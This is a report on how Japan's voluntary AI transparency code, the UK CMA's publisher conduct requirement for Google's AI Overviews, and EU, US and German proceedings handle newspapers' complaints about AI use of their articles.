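Suppose the Aosawa Shimbun also supplies the maternity-ward story to a news portal, and an AI company copies it there. If the newspaper asks the company whether it copied the story from the newspaper's own site, the company can truthfully answer no. The newspaper could also ask about the portal's address, but only if it guesses the right one, which it often won't be able to do when data passes through several firms.

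#### What the AI industry gained

Businesses did at least as well as the newspapers. The final text states that the Code isn't legally binding and that companies don't have to reveal trade secrets or information about safety and security. The government also removed a request for details of parameter settings and narrowed the range of companies covered. It dropped a reference to the EU's AI Act to avoid implying that the Code was similar.

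On 20 August the Business Software Alliance welcomed several of these changes as improvements, although Principles 2 and 3, which it had wanted removed, remained. Okada Yosuke, the founder of ABEJA and a member of the panel, told the meeting on 18 August that AI companies would find the new version easier to follow.

The draft would have let AI companies using open-source software disclose the software's licence if they couldn't provide the other information. The government deleted this exception because businesses and rights holders both questioned it.

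### The first filings

The secretariat began accepting notifications on 26 October 2026, and five companies filed that day: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions (春夏冬, 2026, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*). OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and LY Corp. weren't on the list of 27 October. Their absence is weak evidence of whether they intend to file, since it was only the second day and the secretariat had warned that new entries could take time to appear.

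| Company | Questions from rights holders (Principle 2) | Questions from users (Principle 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Declines, with reasons | Declines, with reasons |
| ABEJA | Declines, saying it doesn't hold the addresses | Declines for the same reason |
| SB Intuitions | Answers within a range it considers reasonable | Answers within a range it considers reasonable |

A model developer can at least offer to answer questions, as SB Intuitions has done. Its declaration covers its Sarashina3 models, and it has published a policy on the scope and timing of its replies. The usefulness of its replies will depend on its records and on what it considers reasonable.

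#### What Google disclosed

Google's filing covers the foundation models and generative AI services it offers to the public in Japan. Under Principle 1, Google described its models and data practices and referred to its public list of crawlers. It also said website owners can use Google-Extended to decide whether Google may use their content for training and some other purposes. That control doesn't apply to AI Overviews or AI Mode, so it doesn't address the association's main complaint about Google.

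Google rejected Principles 2 and 3, saying that disclosure by individual web address doesn't reflect current technical reality. It gave three reasons:

- A model isn't a database and doesn't store the original data or its addresses.
- Google has no reliable way at present to tell outsiders whether it used a particular address in training.
- An answer might reveal trade secrets or information about safety.

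The first reason repeats the Business Software Alliance's argument and has the same flaw. The second could mean that the task is impossible or that Google hasn't built a system for it. If the task is impossible, Google's explanation is acceptable under the Code, provided its grounds are good enough. If Google merely lacks a system, it should also have said when one would be ready, but it gave no date.

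The third reason is harder to dismiss, since the Code doesn't force anyone to reveal trade secrets. But companies are expected to consider a request seriously and discuss it with the person asking, even when secrets may be involved. Google avoids that discussion by declining all such requests in advance. The secretariat doesn't review filings, so nobody will rule on whether this is good enough.

All three reasons are about training and would be much less convincing for AI Overviews. A newspaper that wants to know how Google uses its articles there would need figures on how often Google retrieved them, including the times it didn't show a link. The Code doesn't call for such figures, so a company could comply with every principle and still leave a newspaper unable to work out a fair fee.

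### Is any of this binding?

The government's annual intellectual property plan for 2026 points towards firmer measures, but it is a programme of work, not a law. *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reported in June that the plan set up work on the transparency code, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. Collective enforcement could matter a great deal to regional newspapers. The Aosawa Shimbun can't afford an investigation like the Yomiuri's before it sued Perplexity, but 50 regional papers might be able to share the cost.

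As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have submitted a copyright amendment on AI search to the Diet, so the association's proposed legal duty to respect refusals has not become law.

No Japanese law yet places a binding duty specifically on AI search services, but they must still obey general laws, including the Antimonopoly Act and the Copyright Act. Ignoring a robots.txt refusal can count against them under these laws.

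The secretariat told the panel in August that it would have to consider legislation if experience with Principles 2 and 3 showed a need. Furukawa, the digital minister, said in October that the government would follow the filings and update the Code as necessary. Neither set a deadline or said how many companies would have to refuse before the government decided the voluntary code wasn't working.

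## How have regulators and courts abroad dealt with the same complaint?

Britain has gone furthest. Since 3 December 2026, it has legally required Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search. The European Commission opened an investigation into much the same complaint in December 2025, and an American judge dismissed two lawsuits about it in autumn 2026. Japanese newspapers already benefit from the British rule because Google offers the new opt-out worldwide, but no Japanese law requires Google to keep offering it.

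### Britain's power to write rules for one company

A 2024 Act lets the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) write rules for a single company. The CMA must first designate the company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, which roughly means lasting market power in something many other businesses depend on. It can then impose a "conduct requirement", which must be proportionate, be of a type the Act lists, and serve one of three purposes: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, for five years.

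The CMA only has to identify a problem and choose a remedy whose burdens aren't out of proportion to its aim. It doesn't have to prove that Google broke the law, so it avoids the arguments over dependence and transactions that the JFTC would face under the Antimonopoly Act.

On 28 January 2026 the CMA published the proposal that the association cited as a model in April. The CMA thought publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their pages, too little information about that use, and too little credit in the answers. It published the final version on 3 June, and its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records how publishers and Google argued over the draft.

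Publishers won a significant change on fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The draft had not covered fine-tuning of the models behind AI Overviews. The *Guardian*'s owner and others objected that Google could use articles for fine-tuning even after a publisher had refused to let it retrieve them. Google argued that a control over fine-tuning could make it worse at judging a page's relevance. It later told the CMA that it could comply and didn't expect to need an additional control.

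### What publishers can refuse

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers use two controls to keep pages collected for search out of AI training and retrieval, both inside and outside the search engine.

| Use of the article | In AI Overviews and AI Mode | In Gemini and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Search Console switch | Google-Extended |
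| Training, including fine-tuning | Google-Extended | Google-Extended |

Google doesn't have to remove articles that are already in a model. Many publishers also wanted Google-Extended split into separate controls for training and for Gemini's answers, but Google doesn't have to do that either. It had complained that a split would let publishers stay in Gemini's answers for the traffic while refusing the training that makes Gemini possible.

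Google has to let publishers refuse retrieval for AI answers in search, either for a whole directory or for a single page. Google objected that page-level refusals would force it to keep re-crawling sites. The CMA had seen no evidence of this, and said Google already offers page-level settings for other purposes. The Aosawa Shimbun could use a page-level setting to keep one hospital investigation out of AI answers without moving it to a separate part of its site.

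Google may not get around a refusal by, for example, knowingly paying another firm to crawl the site. But the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* still allow it to take the articles from open datasets that obtained them legally. The *Financial Times* and other publishers called this a loophole, because people often dispute whether such datasets are legal. They have a good point about training, but the loophole matters less for answers about this morning's news, which the datasets are unlikely to contain yet.

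#### Protection of ordinary listings

Google must not push a publisher down the ordinary results for opting out, or make its listing less attractive. The CMA specifies that the publisher shouldn't lose its snippets, as the Aosawa Shimbun would have with the older "nosnippet" tag.

The ban covers ranking signals and changes whose *purpose* is to disadvantage publishers that opt out. The CMA accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect on its rankings. If the Aosawa Shimbun fell from third place to sixth after opting out, its editor could not tell whether the drop was a penalty or a side effect. The CMA's separate *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* of 17 June 2026 may help, because it obliges Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside its AI features.

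The protection may also fail to cover the Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews. It applies only to search outside the AI features, so Google could argue that it excludes them. An analyst quoted by Search Engine Journal expects publishers that opt out to lose their places in the carousels, though Google hasn't confirmed this.

#### Why the CMA didn't order a second crawler

Many publishers, including the BBC, wanted Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI. The association had asked for a similar separation in June 2025. The CMA thought separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective, but that separate crawlers would cost considerably more. Google would have to crawl the whole web a second time, even though this might add little to the load on any one newspaper's server.

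Publishers argued that they could monitor separate crawlers more easily. The CMA replied that Google could still pass pages between its internal systems, so somebody would have to inspect those systems either way. I find that persuasive, although a second crawler would have let a newspaper enforce its refusal at its own server instead of relying on a setting that Google runs.

### What publishers can now see

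Google also has to tell publishers how often its AI features show their pages and how often people click through. It began adding clicks to its reports for sites worldwide on 1 December, two days before the British deadline, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). Editors can now see how many readers reached an article from AI answers. Google also shows broad search topics, but withholds individual queries for privacy reasons. That same week, it published documentation on how its AI search picks pages, according to *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* (Southern, 2026).

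The figures cover AI Overviews and AI Mode together. Publishers had asked for separate figures because people use the two features differently and may click less in one than in the other. Google replied that users move back and forth between them, and the CMA accepted combined figures.

The CMA also expects Google to mark visits that come from AI features. A newspaper can then test Google's argument that these clicks are higher quality by checking whether those readers stay longer or subscribe more often. This is better than a quality score from Google because the newspaper can use its own definition of a valuable reader.

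When Google announced the click figures, it said that 50 per cent of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall, which means about half do not. The comparison is also of little use for measuring lost visits, because a link in an Overview can have a respectable click-through rate even if the Overview has stopped many other people from clicking on anything.

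A click count also can't show a newspaper what it would gain by opting out, but a page-level control would let it find out. The Aosawa Shimbun could exclude a random half of its new articles from AI Overviews for a few months and compare visits from Google to the two halves. It would need a lot of articles, because some stories attract far more readers than others, and it would have to exclude each one before most people had read it. The comparison would show the effect of the paper's own participation, which is what an editor needs to know when deciding whether to opt out. It wouldn't show the effect of AI Overviews in general.

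### What the British requirement leaves out

Google doesn't have to pay anyone, but the CMA expects that the power to refuse will strengthen news organisations' position when they negotiate with Google. Its notes allow Google to make a deal with a publisher over whether the publisher opts out.

Several respondents doubted that this would be enough. They argued that AI Overviews are now so prominent that publishers may not dare to opt out, and some wanted the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. On its help page, Google warns publishers considering an opt-out that content from other sites will remain in the AI features and may look similar to theirs. The CMA acknowledged the respondents' concern but on payment committed only to bringing forward further measures "if needed".

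Two respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, wanted compulsory licensing instead. They argued that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined a European Union directive that gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. The association's proposed legal duty to respect refusals could have the same weakness, because it would also leave publishers to negotiate the price themselves.

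The CMA made concessions to Google on crediting sources too. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. But the CMA dropped a draft reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, partly because it is technically hard to identify them. Any scheme that pays newspapers according to their contribution has the same problem. The CMA also declined to require a special complaints procedure for wrong attributions because it thought this would be too onerous for an index of billions of sites.

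Publishers will have to wait to see whether the requirement works. Google must report to the CMA every six months for the first year and then annually, including data on how many publishers use each control. The CMA also plans to monitor traffic and any deals between publishers and Google. It considers the potential benefits very large but says it can't state them precisely.

### What this gives a Japanese newspaper

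The requirement covers answers that Google shows to people in the United Kingdom, but it protects publishers from any country. The CMA chose this scope partly so that publishers who opted out wouldn't lose readers to foreign rivals who had no such choice. The Aosawa Shimbun therefore has a right under British law to keep its article on maternity ward closures out of an answer shown in London, but has to rely on Google's own policy for answers shown in Japan.

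Google planned from the start to extend its switch beyond Britain, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Running one system was probably simpler than building a separate one for Britain, though the CMA would have allowed either.

| | In Britain | In Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing AI answers for a site or directory | Legal duty | Available at Google's discretion |
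| Refusing for a single page | Legal duty from 3 March 2027 | Up to Google |
| No penalty in ordinary search | Legal duty | Google says the switch isn't a ranking signal |
| Click figures for AI features | Legal duty | Available at Google's discretion |
| Payment for articles | No duty | No duty |

The JFTC can't simply copy the British requirement. Japan's smartphone competition act, which came into full force in December 2025, somewhat resembles the British law, and the JFTC has designated Google under it for several services, including its search engine. But the Diet wrote the duties into the act itself, and the main one on search results forbids a company to favour its own services over its competitors'. A newspaper could try to argue that an AI Overview above its link breaks this rule. Even if that argument succeeded, it would address only the Overview's position and wouldn't give the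 newspaper control over its articles.

A more promising way to make Google's policy binding in Japan is the JFTC's commitment procedure. A company under investigation proposes measures, and the JFTC can approve them without finding a violation. Google settled a case about search advertising technology for Yahoo! Japan this way in 2024. Google has already built the switch and the reports, so a commitment to keep them would be a small burden. However, the JFTC would first have to go beyond a survey and open a case.

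### The European investigation

Magali Eben, a competition-law scholar at the University of Glasgow, sees the British requirement as part of a wider trend of competition authorities examining how search and AI services use content. The European Commission, the largest of these authorities, opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse and still appear in search. It is also looking at Google's use of YouTube videos for AI, and at whether Google has access to content that rival AI developers can't get.

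The Commission doesn't appear to have reached a decision by early December 2026. The CMA said in June that it would take account of developments in other jurisdictions, and gave the Commission's investigation as an example.

The Commission should find it easy to show that Google is dominant, given Google's share of search. It will be harder to show that Google's terms for publishers were unfair. A European decision on that question could be quite useful in Japan, because the JFTC would have to answer nearly the same question about disadvantage to publishers. A finding of dominance would be less useful there, because it wouldn't show that a regional newspaper depends on Google.

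As in Japan, Google's switch has probably made payment and past conduct the more important issues in the European case.

### The American lawsuits

Chegg, which sells homework help to students, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Billboard*, both sued Google in the federal court in Washington over AI Overviews. They relied on competition law rather than copyright. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) described Penske's suit as a new approach after AI companies had won two copyright rulings in June 2025.

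In January 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss Penske's case. The company called the suit an attack on lawful product improvements and denied any coercion, tying or harm to competition, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026).

The judge, Amit Mehta, was the one who had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He had even said that the situation "seems really unfair". But he refused to hear oral argument, which he considered "unnecessary", as MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* reports, and in autumn 2026 he dismissed both suits. There were three main reasons:

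- **No agreement.** Some of the claims required an agreement between Google and the publishers, and a policy that Google adopts alone isn't one.
- **No separate products.** A tying claim needs two products, and the companies hadn't shown that AI Overviews were separate from search.
- **No properly defined market.** A court can't judge whether Google harmed competition in a market until someone has said what that market includes.

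Mehta had already rejected a similar tying claim in March 2026, in a suit by the Helena World Chronicle, a newspaper publisher in Arkansas. In a normal tying case, a customer who wants one product has to buy another. Here, a newspaper supplies articles in return for a search listing and buys nothing from Google. "Coercive or not, this is simply not a tying arrangement", Mehta wrote, according to the British trade publication Press Gazette. He thought Gemini was easier to see as a separate product than AI Overviews, but that a tying claim based on Gemini would still be implausible.

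It's unclear whether Chegg or Penske has appealed. The dismissals don't mean that AI Overviews did publishers no harm, because at this stage of an American case the judge asks whether the alleged facts would amount to a violation if they were true, and doesn't weigh the evidence.

Much of this reasoning wouldn't apply to the association's main charge in Japan, which doesn't require a defined market or two separate products. Mehta described an exchange in which Google offers one thing on condition that it gets another, and that fits the Japanese offence rather well. His remark about unfairness would also count for more in Japan, where unfair treatment is part of the offence.

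The point about agreement should worry Japanese newspapers more, because they would still need to show a trading relationship with Google, though not an agreement that restrains competition.

### The German ruling on false answers

A German court ruled in June 2026 on false statements in Google's AI Overviews. The ruling concerns liability for errors, not the use of articles, though people sometimes mention it together with the publishers' complaints. A company falsely accused of fraud in an Overview may have a claim even if Google used no newspaper's work. Such a rule would not help a newspaper whose article Google summarised accurately, even if the newspaper lost many readers.

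The closest Japanese parallel is therefore the Asahi and the Nikkei's claim that Perplexity cited them as sources for false answers. A foreign ruling on who is responsible for an AI answer might interest the Tokyo court, but it is not relevant to the two newspapers' copyright claims or to the association's accusation against Google.
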